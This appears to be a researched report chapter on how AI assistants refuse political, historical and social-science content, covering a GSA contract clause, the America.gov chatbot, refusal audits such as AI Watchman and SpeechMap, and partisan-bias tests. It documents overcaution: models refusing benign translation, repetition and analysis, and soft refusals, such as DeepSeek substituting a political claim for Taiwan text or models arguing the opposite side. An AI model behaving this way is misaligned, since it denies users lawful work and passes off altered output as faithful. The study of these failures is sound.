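The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, initially proposed a stronger rule. The first draft of its standard contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), provided that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Suppliers would not have had to retrain their models. The clause would have been a rare American rule against refusing too much, but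 it would have protected only the government's own use.

The draft appeared during a dispute about military use. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, and Trump afterwards ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA (2026) said in a statement that it removed Anthropic from its purchasing programmes on February 27, 2026, and reversed the decision after a court paused the president's directive a month later. The dispute wasn't about political texts, but other suppliers could see from it that a large customer may punish a company for what its model won't do.

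GSA dropped the ban on refusals from its second draft in June, according to another law firm, Wiley Rein, in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone and that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and may suspend its use at any time. The clause overrides a supplier's conflicting policies where it applies, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Suppliers would probably worry more about opinionated answers than about polite refusals.

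### The America.gov chatbot

The US government also runs an assistant for the public. America.gov, which Trump launched on September 29, 2026, uses Gemini and Grok to help people find federal services and information. Google and xAI trained the models, but the government operates the assistant and can add its own instructions and filters.

On launch day, the Associated Press asked the America.gov chatbot about several of Trump's favourite claims. It replied that official sources did not show fraud changing the outcome of the 2020 election, and that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot now declined to answer "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or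 convicted of felonies, both of which are matters of public record.

The next morning, the chatbot's answers about who won the 2020 election varied, according to Lotz's *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (2026). It told Lotz, "I do not provide political commentary, including election results," but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. Another colleague, in Florida, found that the response depended on the wording of the question. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, the chatbot was answering Lotz's questions again. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) adds that on the day the chatbot declined to analyse past elections, it still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

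Nobody has publicly established the cause. Fortune blames the White House in its headline on the Associated Press story, but the main evidence for that is the timing. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated" to provide accurate information, and GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's question about the chatbot's guardrails.

David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested to Lotz that these questions may be so close to what the model treats as too political that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini and Grok may also handle them differently, and the site can reuse stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an organisation that evaluates AI, also told Lotz that chance might be responsible, but said the guardrails could be skewing answers towards what the president or his party wants.

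Chance, stored answers and the use of two models can easily explain why colleagues got different replies on the same morning. They explain less well why refusals started during the launch event and kept referring to "political" questions or commentary. It seems more likely that someone changed the system prompt or a filter, but we don't know who or why. An official may have wanted to spare the president embarrassment, or the team may have seen a tool for finding government services become a news story about elections and restricted it to its original purpose. The surviving answer about inflation is slight evidence against a careful effort to protect Trump, but not against a hasty one.

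Whatever the motive, the refusal treated the winner of an election as a matter of opinion rather than fact. But the order's demand for truthful responses doesn't clearly forbid a model from refusing to respond, so the chatbot could decline to say who won the 2020 election without obviously violating the government's own principle.

### Why a cautious company refuses more than the law asks

Like the booksellers in *Smith v. California*, AI companies have a reason to practise collateral censorship, which means withholding lawful material for fear of liability. They bear the penalty if an answer breaks the law, but the reader gets most of the benefit if the answer is useful.

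Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 10,000 requests to summarise articles alleging misconduct by politicians. One of the summaries would be defamatory, and the company can't tell which. That summary would do $1,000 of harm, which the company would have to pay for. The company earns 5 cents for each summary, and each is worth 50 cents to its reader. Answering every request would earn the company $500 and cost it $1,000, so it does better by refusing all 10,000, including the 9,999 it could lawfully have answered.

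| | Answer all 10,000 | Refuse all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's result, if refusing costs it nothing | −$500 | $0 |
| Company's result, if each refusal costs it 6 cents | −$500 | −$600 |
| Benefit to readers, minus harm from the defamatory summary | about $4,000 | $0 |

Answering would do about $4,000 of good overall, but the company refuses because it collects only a tenth of what the summaries are worth to readers. As the second row shows, the company will answer if refusing costs it more than 5 cents, for instance in lost customers or bad publicity.

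Better screening would also help. If the company could narrow the danger to 100 suspicious requests, it would refuse those, answer the other 9,900 and earn $495. But it wouldn't pay more than $495 for that screening, or about 5 cents for each of the 10,000 requests. This is one reason to expect crude filters even at a company with no political aims.

AI companies worry about being harmed by what their assistants write. The February and October 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec both list protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals. In 2025 the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta because its assistant had falsely linked him to the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Meta settled and took him on as an adviser on political bias. It is hard to imagine a comparable lawsuit over a summary that an assistant declined to write.

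But the example assumes that the company can't be sure what is lawful and that refusing does little harm to its business. The looser rules of 2025 suggest that companies think refusals hurt their business, since otherwise they would have had little commercial reason to reduce refusals. To show that fear of liability causes refusals, researchers would need something like a change in the law in one country, followed by a rise in refusals there but not elsewhere.

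Governments can also discourage refusals. China's 5 percent ceiling does this for the questions in the second bank, and GSA's first draft would have done it for federal agencies. Neither would have helped El Touny, a private user asking about a war that a company may prefer not to discuss. The main risk to a company in refusing users like her is that they may switch to another assistant, which they can do only if they notice the refusal and have an alternative.

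## How often do models refuse to repeat texts about social issues?

Every two weeks, Dai and colleagues run AI Watchman, a system that prompts models to repeat Wikipedia pages about social issues, from gun policy to the Cultural Revolution. In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of these requests on average. Those rates are low, but encyclopedia pages are among the mildest political texts, and DeepSeek's model refused nearly a third of the requests on one group of subjects.

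### How AI Watchman works

Asking a model to repeat a text rules out ignorance as a reason for refusing, because the text is in the request. Testers can also keep the instruction fixed and change only the text. If the model then repeats one text and refuses another, the cause must be either a difference between the texts or chance.

Dai and colleagues took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted the 421 topics by hand into 52 categories, with all 20 additions in one called "Chinese Sensitive Topics". For each topic they searched Wikipedia, kept up to ten pages and removed irrelevant ones, which left 3,121 different pages. Some pages belong to several topics, so a full run has 3,774 entries. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits can't affect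 the results. They also machine-translated every page into Chinese instead of using Chinese Wikipedia, whose articles differ in content.

The system puts the words "repeat after me:" before each page and sends it to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model. DeepSeek also receives the Chinese versions. The system runs the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint too, a classifier that flags content such as violence, hate and sexual material. Earlier research suggests that ChatGPT uses this classifier to check both users' messages and the model's replies.

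A reply counted as a refusal if it was an error message or contained a phrase from a list, such as "I can't repeat". The researchers compiled the list by reading each model's replies from its first run. When an OpenAI model rejected a page as too long, the system cut the page to its first 19,000 characters, roughly the median length, and tried again. A second rejection counted as a refusal. Soft refusals didn't count, and the list would miss refusals worded differently, so the published rates are probably too low.

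### What the models refused

| System | All pages | Chinese Sensitive Topics | Category with the most refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Chinese Sensitive Topics |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Chinese Sensitive Topics |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | Chinese Sensitive Topics |

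The overall rates depend heavily on which topics the researchers chose. DeepSeek and OpenAI's moderation endpoint have almost identical rates in the first column, but DeepSeek refused about six times as many pages on Chinese subjects. If the list had included 40 such topics instead of 20, DeepSeek's overall rate would have been higher with no change in its behaviour.

DeepSeek was also very consistent. Over the whole period, only seven pages in English and three in Chinese were repeated on some occasions and refused on others, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1 and 62 for GPT-5. Many of DeepSeek's refusals were the same error message, "Content Exists Risk". This message and the consistency suggest a filter that detects particular content. DeepSeek refused about as often in English as in Chinese, but the topics differed somewhat. It refused pages on freedom of speech and liberalism in China more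 often in English, and pages on the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule more often in Chinese.

Of the pages that OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged, 81.5 percent were flagged for violence. These included an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and their daughter, a page on human rights violations in Turkmenistan, and many descriptions of television police dramas. Chinese history probably tops its list because so much of it is violent, not because OpenAI wants to protect the Chinese government. A July 2024 version of the classifier flagged only 12 of the 3,774 entries, while the 2025 version flagged about 90. If ChatGPT blocks whatever the classifier flags, its users would have seen about twice as many refusals from the classifier as from GPT-5 itself.

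Dai and colleagues take the drop in refusals from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 as confirming OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But 69.8 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals mentioned length, compared with 5.2 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1 percent of the pages. So GPT-5 may refuse less mostly because it copies long texts more readily. Length may also explain some of GPT-4.1's refusals to copy pages about American politicians, since Wikipedia's biographies of presidents are very long.

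Length may instead have sometimes been a pretext. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", calling it "a very long, detailed, and sensitive passage". The page is longer than 97 percent of the others, but the researchers counted over 380 times when GPT-4.1 repeated a longer one. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the refusal, but the subject may not explain it either, because a model that refuses long pages at random will sometimes refuse one about the Uyghurs. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could pad a harmless page to the same length and ask GPT-4.1 to repeat each page a hundred times.

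GPT-5 more often gave reasons related to content. It wouldn't repeat "Ethnic stereotype" because the page contained derogatory stereotypes, though a page on that subject can hardly avoid them. It refused to repeat "Tech bro", which has a section on the technology industry's alignment with Trump, because it couldn't verify recent claims about real people. But it repeated many other pages about recent events and public figures. OpenAI's models also cited copyright in some refusals, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to copy its text with attribution.

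AI Watchman left out soft refusals. For example, GPT-5 sometimes offered a "neutral" summary or a version without the graphic parts, or began copying and stopped partway. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat text about Taiwan in April 2025, it wrote instead that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". AI Watchman's rules wouldn't count this as a refusal, but it seems worse than an error message because a user who hadn't read the original could mistake the reply for a faithful copy. Dai and colleagues report that OpenAI is moving away from outright refusals towards partial answers, so a falling refusal rate could mean that models repeat more of what people give them, or only that they refuse less openly.

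### Did refusals follow the news?

AI Watchman can detect changes that a single audit would miss, and two of the changes it found coincided with political events. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, during Gaza ceasefire negotiations, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. In the first week of September, as the Texas legislature passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who mail abortion pills into the state, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion pages rose from zero to 20 percent. OpenAI had not announced either change. Dai and colleagues suggest political pressure may be the cause but acknowledge that they are speculating.

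These percentages are based on small counts. The abortion figure rests on two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and since a topic has at most ten pages, the rise for Israel was at most four pages. GPT-4.1's run on August 18 also covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries, so it may have missed some of the Israel pages. A partial run can create a spike by itself. DeepSeek's measured rate in English rose from 2.5 to 4.7 percent in late August because that run covered fewer than half the entries, while the number of refusals fell from 96 to 69.

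Tracking 52 categories across several models also means that some category will jump by chance in most fortnights, and something in the news will nearly always seem to explain it.

The researchers investigated this problem for abortion, where GPT-4.1's refusal rate had also risen, to 30 percent. They sent it the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and avoided the task without saying so the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the regular runs. If its refusal rate for that page had always been 75 percent, it would have had only a one-in-sixteen chance of repeating the page in two runs in a row. GPT-4.1 probably did become stricter about abortion, as the researchers conclude, but the results don't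 show why.

GPT-5's stated reasons for refusing the two pages were "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the refusals, but they fit a rule about drugs better than a reaction to a Texas bill.

The later *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) is more cautious. It reports that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level within a week, which chance explains at least as well as a company policy does, and that refusals on Israel "may have" substantially increased. It recommends sending each prompt 15 to 25 times. The published version of AI Watchman, which Metaxa helped build, sent each page only once per run because of the cost. Dai and colleagues estimated that weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in fees, so the recommended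 repeats would raise that to about $170,000 to $360,000.

### What a repetition test misses

Hardly anyone asks an assistant to copy out a Wikipedia page they already have. People are more likely to want a summary or translation, and a model that refuses to repeat a text may still summarise it. When GPT-5 declined to repeat "Ethnic stereotype", it gave a short summary without being asked.

AI Watchman also queries the models through the interface that software developers use, while most people use a website or an app. According to Lantern's summary of *Dual Standards* (2026), researchers sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini both ways, and the websites moderated their replies more. GPT-4o rated 18 percent of the website replies as moderated, compared with 13 percent from ChatGPT's developer interface and 9 percent from Gemini's. The size of the gap is very uncertain. ChatGPT's website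 was 1.4 times as restrictive as its developer interface when GPT-4o judged the replies, but 15.6 times as restrictive when Claude did.

Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia for its neutral tone, so that a refusal would more likely be due to the subject than the style. But many of the texts that people need help with are not neutral. Historians read propaganda, and social scientists read hate speech and interviews with victims of violence.

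### Refusals met by historians and social scientists

Historians ask AI models to reproduce texts. American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* describes how Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, changed what AI could offer people who transcribe historical documents, work that some projects still gave to human staff and volunteers. If the model skips a passage, later readers of the transcript may never learn that the passage existed.

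The most careful measurement is in Tekgürler's *LLMs for Translation* (2025), which had Gemini 1.5 Pro translate, sentence by sentence, the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier captured by the Austrians in the late seventeenth century. Gemini left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated on the first attempt, and 174 (23 percent) remained untranslated after a second. Ottoman Turkish is difficult and little digitised, so Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation, and Gemini still left out 19 percent. The memoir's content, rather than its language, therefore probably caused most of the refusals.

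Gemini's filter scored each sentence for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. The only sentence to trigger all four categories was Osman's description of being beaten, taken to a blacksmith's workshop and put in shackles. The Ottoman word for "workshop" means "brothel" in modern Turkish, which probably explains the sexual label. With the adjustable filters off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", so the filter had blocked a sentence that the model could translate. The filter also blocked an eyewitness account of Austrian officers shooting their own soldiers to stop them from murdering Muslims, labelling it harassment and hate speech.

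Even with those filters off, Gemini would not translate a test sentence in which a 15-year-old girl said she had been sexually assaulted. A company has good reason to be strict about sexual content involving children, but a victim might need to say this to a police officer who doesn't speak her language.

Tekgürler's 23 percent is a share of sentences, while AI Watchman's rates are shares of whole pages, so we can't compare them directly. A filter that removes a fifth of a book's sentences may leave gaps on almost every page. Tekgürler adds that people notice a bad translation more easily than a missing one, especially when the software moves on to the next sentence after an error.

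*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) tested how well two small models from Meta could list the themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44 percent of the requests, most often over descriptions of violence, even though the researchers had specified that the task was for research. A racial slur that the men used without hostility almost guaranteed a refusal. For some men, refusals removed up to 65 percent of the interview, which Zhu and colleagues call "narrative erasure".

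However, the refusals didn't clearly make the list of themes worse. The best run of each model found all 11 of the main themes that human readers had identified, and the share of refusals in a run was almost uncorrelated with the number of themes it found. Losing half the passages won't hide a theme that comes up throughout an interview, but it may hide a detail that one man mentions once, and the researchers didn't design their measures to detect that. Both models are also far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial assistants, so the 44 percent figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT or Claude would refuse.

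Refusal rates for hateful texts vary widely. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked nine models to rewrite offensive posts without the offensive language. The models refused this benign request between 2.7 and 32.5 percent of the time. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on one collection of posts, 3.7 percent, and the highest on another. The second collection named ethnic and social groups much more often, and the researchers think that models overreact to those names. If so, people who study racism will get more refusals than people who study ordinary rudeness.

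Models sometimes refuse to classify text, too. *Dual Standards* tried to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge whether chatbot replies had been moderated, but the model blocked every request, citing safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o completed the whole task, according to Lantern.

Other reports are anecdotes, which show that such refusals happen but not how often. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson, in *The humanities must have a role in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, write that Gemini Advanced stopped halfway through digitising a document from Nazi Germany. They also describe an AI system that objected to the word "genocide" on a poster for a conference on genocide studies and proposed "G Studies" instead.

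Researchers also lose material when a model doesn't refuse. According to Scimex's *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, a historian found that ChatGPT's summaries of survivors' testimonies left out some of their worst suffering. Any summary leaves things out, so this doesn't show that caution about violence was the cause. That would take evidence that ChatGPT omits violent details more often than other details of similar importance.

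Some studies exclude texts that models refuse to process. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models declined to edit some social media posts on contested topics because the posts contained hateful or offensive language. The researchers removed those posts before their main analysis, which was sensible for their purpose but means that their main results cover only the posts that models agreed to edit.

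### When copyright blocks a political text

An assistant may refuse to reproduce a political text because of copyright rather than any political or violent content. Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech is under copyright, and his estate controls it and charges for commercial use, according to Reason's *Did You Know MLK's "I Have a Dream" Speech is Copyrighted?* The full speech was hard to find long before chatbots existed. A history website's page, *Martin Luther King, Jr.'s "I Have a Dream" Speech*, now has only a notice that the site will remove references to the text being available there, and it gives no reason.

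When an assistant declines to recite the speech, the company is more likely avoiding a lawsuit from the speech's owner than suppressing a text about racism, but a user could easily conclude that it is suppressing the text. The legal risk is greatest when the model recites the speech from memory. A user who pastes in the speech and asks for a Spanish translation already has the text, and OpenAI's rule on transforming supplied content is meant for such requests.

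It can be hard for users to tell whether a refusal is due to copyright. ChatGPT once stopped after the opening lines of "Flower of Scotland", Scotland's unofficial anthem, and warned of a possible breach of its terms or policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT takes on unexpected role of cultural gatekeeper* calls this censorship but says the reasons are unclear. The song dates from the 1960s, so copyright is a good guess. But the next line mentions people who "fought and died", which might have triggered a crude violence filter.

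Copyright checks also cause mistaken refusals. In *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), historians asked an early version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to transcribe handwritten documents, and many requests failed with the code "recitation", which means the output too closely resembles existing text. A later version occasionally stopped on one document and named a website where the text supposedly appeared. In *SHIELD* (2024), researchers gave models examples of how to refuse requests for copyrighted text. The models then also often refused requests for public domain text, which anyone may copy.

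This caution can spread quickly. The Next Web (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 ChatGPT would imitate the style of dead authors but not living ones. By July 27 it was avoiding requests to write like Charles Dickens, who died in 1870. The change shows that a restriction linked to copyright can extend far beyond what the law seems to require, although imitating a style is different from copying a text.

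Even an accurate copyright rule would affect some political speakers more than others. Speeches that federal officials write as part of their jobs have no copyright in the United States. President Kennedy's civil rights address from June 1963 is therefore free to copy, but King's speech from that August is under copyright. An assistant that recited only uncopyrighted texts would give users Kennedy's full speech but not King's, even though nobody had chosen between them on political grounds.

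A tester can use this difference to identify the cause of a refusal. If an assistant recites Kennedy's address, declines to recite King's and summarises both, copyright is the likely explanation. If it won't summarise King's speech either, copyright is a poor explanation, because anyone may legally describe what King said in their own words.

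## Do refusals favour one political side?

Recent tests don't show that AI models consistently refuse one political side more than the other, but most of them could easily have missed such a bias because they don't separate left-wing requests from right-wing ones. They report how often a model refuses, and sometimes on which topics, but even a model that rarely refuses may refuse mostly one side's requests.

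### Measuring one-sidedness

In 2023, critics complained that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Two requests like these, which differ only in the politician, are called paired prompts. To measure whether a model refuses one side more often, a tester writes hundreds of pairs, sends the model both prompts in each, and subtracts one side's refusal rate from the other's.

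Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester sends 1,000 pairs to each of two models.

| | Refusals, side A | Refusals, side B | Overall refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 38 | 2 | 2% | 3.6 points |
| Second model | 300 | 300 | 30% | 0 points |

The first model would rank far better by overall refusal rate, yet it refuses side A 19 times as often as side B. The second refuses more requests overall but favours neither side. The first model's gap of 3.6 points also sounds harmless unless the tester reports the ratio with it. When both sides make the same number of requests, the gap can't exceed twice the overall rate, so a model that refuses 2 percent of requests can't have a gap above 4 points, even if every refusal falls on one side.

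Only the pairs in which the model refuses one request and answers the other are evidence of one-sidedness. If six of eight such pairs go against one side, we can't conclude much, because eight coin flips split at least that unevenly 29 percent of the time. A single total can also hide opposite biases on different topics. A model that refuses conservative requests about abortion and liberal ones about guns may have an overall gap of zero.

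Choosing which requests to pair is harder than counting the refusals. Requests to argue for higher and for lower taxes match well, but requests to argue that vaccines are safe and that they are dangerous don't, because a rule against medical falsehoods would block only the second. If one party's supporters ask more often for content that such a rule blocks, they will get more refusals even if the company applies the rule fairly. Counting refusals can't show whether this is bias, because that depends on whether the rule is a good one.

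Refusals may favour a type of government rather than a party. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor reports that models refused to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as they refused to criticise freer ones.

### The Future of Free Speech tests

In August and September 2025, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) sent 64 prompts to each of eight models. They work for The Future of Free Speech, which ran the early test of six chatbots. The prompts concerned disputes such as whether the United States owes reparations for racism, and whether Israel or Palestine is responsible for their conflict. Twenty-four prompts asked for the arguments behind a view, and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted replies that contradicted the request as refusals, but not replies that did the task and added counterarguments.

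| Model | Arguments refused | Facebook posts refused | All prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0% | 7% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0% | 15% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0% | 32% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0% | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 25% | 60% | 47% |

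The six American and French models explained every view they were asked about, but most of them refused some of the posts. The published rates combine the two sides of each dispute, so they do not show whether GPT-5, for example, refused more posts in favour of reparations or against them.

Refusals have become less common since the group began testing. The six chatbots it tested refused more than 40 percent of prompts in 2024 and about 25 percent when it repeated the test in spring 2025, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, an article by Mchangama for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation. Those two figures can be roughly compared, but we shouldn't treat the average of about 17 percent for the eight models in the table as a continuation of the trend, because the group had added prompts and changed which companies it tested.

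Comparing each company's results over time is safer. Between the 2024 test and the one in the table, the refusal rate fell from 64 to 27 percent for Anthropic, from 54 to 9 percent for Google and from 29 to 20 percent for OpenAI. The mix of arguments and posts can't explain this, since arguments made up a little over a third of the prompts both times, judging by the published rates. Easier topics could explain some of the drop, but probably not one as large as Google's.

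For another chapter of the report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University drew 50 news headlines at random from 30 sites popular in the United States, ranging from the Guardian to Infowars. They used models to turn the headlines into 264 questions, such as "Should the $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting be preserved?" They then told GPT-4o, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 to answer each question with a yes and with a no, and to write a social media post arguing for each answer. This produced 1,056 replies per model.

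None of the models openly refused a request. More than 90 percent of the direct answers took the requested side, but the posts did so less reliably.

| Model | "Yes" posts that argued "no" | "No" posts that argued "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13% | 22% |
| Grok 4 | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 3% |

These are soft refusals, and a study that counted only hard refusals would have given all four models a perfect score. GPT-4o also judged which side each post took, and people who checked its judgments found 89 percent of them correct. The rates of 2 or 3 percent may therefore be mostly error, but the difference between 3 and 22 percent is probably too large to be explained that way.

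The Future of Free Speech's *NEW REPORT* (2025), a press release, describes the 22 percent as the result of asking for posts "opposing a specific viewpoint". This makes the result sound more partisan than it is. "Yes" and "no" answers don't correspond to left and right, and Greene and Shapiro had told the models that wrote the questions to accept the headline's premise, so a "no" post often had to argue against something most people believe. For example, when asked to argue that event organisers should not always prioritise safety, DeepSeek wrote that organisers who don't are "playing with fire". That response is unhelpful to the user, but it is hardly evidence of political bias.

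Other examples are more political. When asked to deny that suspending a professor over comments on Gaza would infringe academic freedom, GPT-4o wrote a post against silencing educators. DeepSeek called public broadcasting "a lifeline for education and culture" when asked to argue for cutting it, and praised the Free Palestine movement when asked to call its ideology a danger to public safety. In each case the model switched to a view more common among American liberals. But all four models did write posts in favour of sending the National Guard to quell riots in California. The published examples are also illustrations rather than a random sample. Many topics had only five questions, so GPT-4o's 80 percent rate for "no" posts about free speech means four of five posts. The questions are public, so someone could sort them into left and right and calculate the gap between the two.

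### SpeechMap

SpeechMap, an open research project run by volunteers, tests far more models on harder requests, which call for contentious writing such as a passionate speech for permanently taking the vote away from felons. Another model classifies each reply as completing, evading or denying the request, and the tested model's score is the share of requests it completes. When SpeechMap launched in April 2025, xAI's Grok 3 scored 96.2 percent against an average of 71.3 percent, according to dev.ua's *Developer creates test to “assess freedom of speech” in AI chatbots* (2025). The project has since collected 569,000 replies from 269 models.

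SpeechMap also ranks companies by a six-month moving average of their models' scores, which gives recent releases the most weight. In a 2026 update, the French company Mistral took first place from xAI, Google was third and Anthropic was 20th. xAI fell because of one model, Grok 4.20, which scored 98.2 percent when it reasoned before answering and 62.6 percent when it didn't. Two people using the same model in different modes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it refuses political requests.

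The project's clearest result came from an earlier xAI model, Grok 4 Fast, which completed only about 78 percent of the requests at release, a low rate for the company. According to SpeechMap, someone from xAI then asked for a retest because the company had changed the system prompt to reduce refusals. Without any retraining, the completion rate rose from 77.5 to 94.1 percent for the reasoning version and from 77.9 to 97.9 percent for the non-reasoning version. This is strong evidence that instructions alone can produce or remove most of a model's refusals. It also shows that a company will respond to a public score, at least when it advertises how little its models refuse. SpeechMap's developer calls this the project's first major success. The risk is that companies will learn to do well on SpeechMap's questions and remain cautious about others.

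The scores depend on which model judges the replies. In 2026, SpeechMap replaced GPT-4o with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which cut the average cost of judging a model from $9.91 to 66 cents. In a trial, most candidate judges agreed with GPT-4o on just under 80 percent of replies, and evasive replies were the hardest to classify. The switch changed about 5 percent of all judgments, but the overall share of completed requests fell only from 63.8 to 63.6 percent. Some models' scores changed more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 34.9 to 29.0 percent, and Anthropic's score fell by 3.6 points, more than any other company's.

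The judge is now a model from one of the leading competitors, which is uncomfortable. However, the old judge came from OpenAI, which ranked 16th of 19 companies under it, so a judge doesn't necessarily favour its maker. Political bias in the judge would be more damaging to a comparison between left and right. If a judge tends to call a half-hearted conservative speech "evasive" and an equally half-hearted liberal one "complete", the results will show a gap that isn't in the model being tested.

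SpeechMap's headline scores don't show whether a company's refusals favour the left or the right. A company whose few refusals all protect one politician can rank first, ahead of a company that ranks 20th because its models refuse every kind of inflammatory speech. The leaderboard doesn't reveal such patterns, but researchers can look for them in SpeechMap's public data.

### The companies' own tests

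In October 2025, OpenAI described a political-bias evaluation with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model scores the replies for five faults, one of which is declining to engage with a political question without a good reason. OpenAI reported that such refusals were rare, but a low average doesn't show whether the few that occur fall mostly on one side.

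Anthropic's evaluation comes closer to measuring the gap. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing ideological perspectives, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including humorous stories and attempts to persuade the user. A Claude model grades whether the two replies in a pair show similar depth and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether either is a refusal. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt. The model scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 percent of the prompts, down from 5.1 percent.

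The refusal rate combines both sides, but it limits how large the gap between their separate rates could be. A rate of 2.1 percent means about 57 refusals among 2,700 prompts. If they all fell on one side, the gap would be 4.2 points. The even-handedness score makes that unlikely. If it is roughly the share of pairs that Claude answered evenly, only about 23 pairs were uneven. Those should include any pair in which Claude refused one side and helped the other, so the gap would be at most 1.7 points. These results are good, but Anthropic wrote the test and its own model did the grading. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer version released since then.

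Anthropic's model refuses 2 percent of political prompts in the company's own test, but Anthropic ranks 20th in SpeechMap's 2026 update, partly because the update covered earlier Claude models. The requests also differ. Anthropic's pairs present the two sides of ordinary political debates, while SpeechMap deliberately looks for speech that models may refuse to write. So Claude may treat the mainstream left and right alike and still refuse many people whose views are further from the mainstream, which a test that pairs only Democratic and Republican positions won't detect.

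### When the user's politics matter

All of these tests send requests without describing the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, began each conversation with a short introduction in which an invented user mentioned their politics, age, sex, ethnicity or favourite American football team. The user then made a request, such as for a defence of gun control. In more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which powered the free version of ChatGPT at the time, whether the model refused depended heavily on this introduction.

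| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a conservative position | 44% refused | 76% refused |
| Request for a liberal position | 68% refused | 40% refused |

The rates are so high because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some invented users and not for others, and because they counted a change of subject as a refusal. The differences between the rates are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. If half the users were conservative and half liberal, GPT-3.5 would have refused 60 percent of the conservative requests and 54 percent of the liberal ones, a gap of 6 points. Changing the user's politics made a difference of about 30 points. An ordinary paired test would have found a slight tilt against conservative positions and missed the much larger effect of the user's politics.

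Conservatives and liberals who asked for their own side's case got similar treatment. The effect most hurt people who asked for the other side's case, perhaps to understand it or prepare for a debate. Critics of bias usually worry about a different group.

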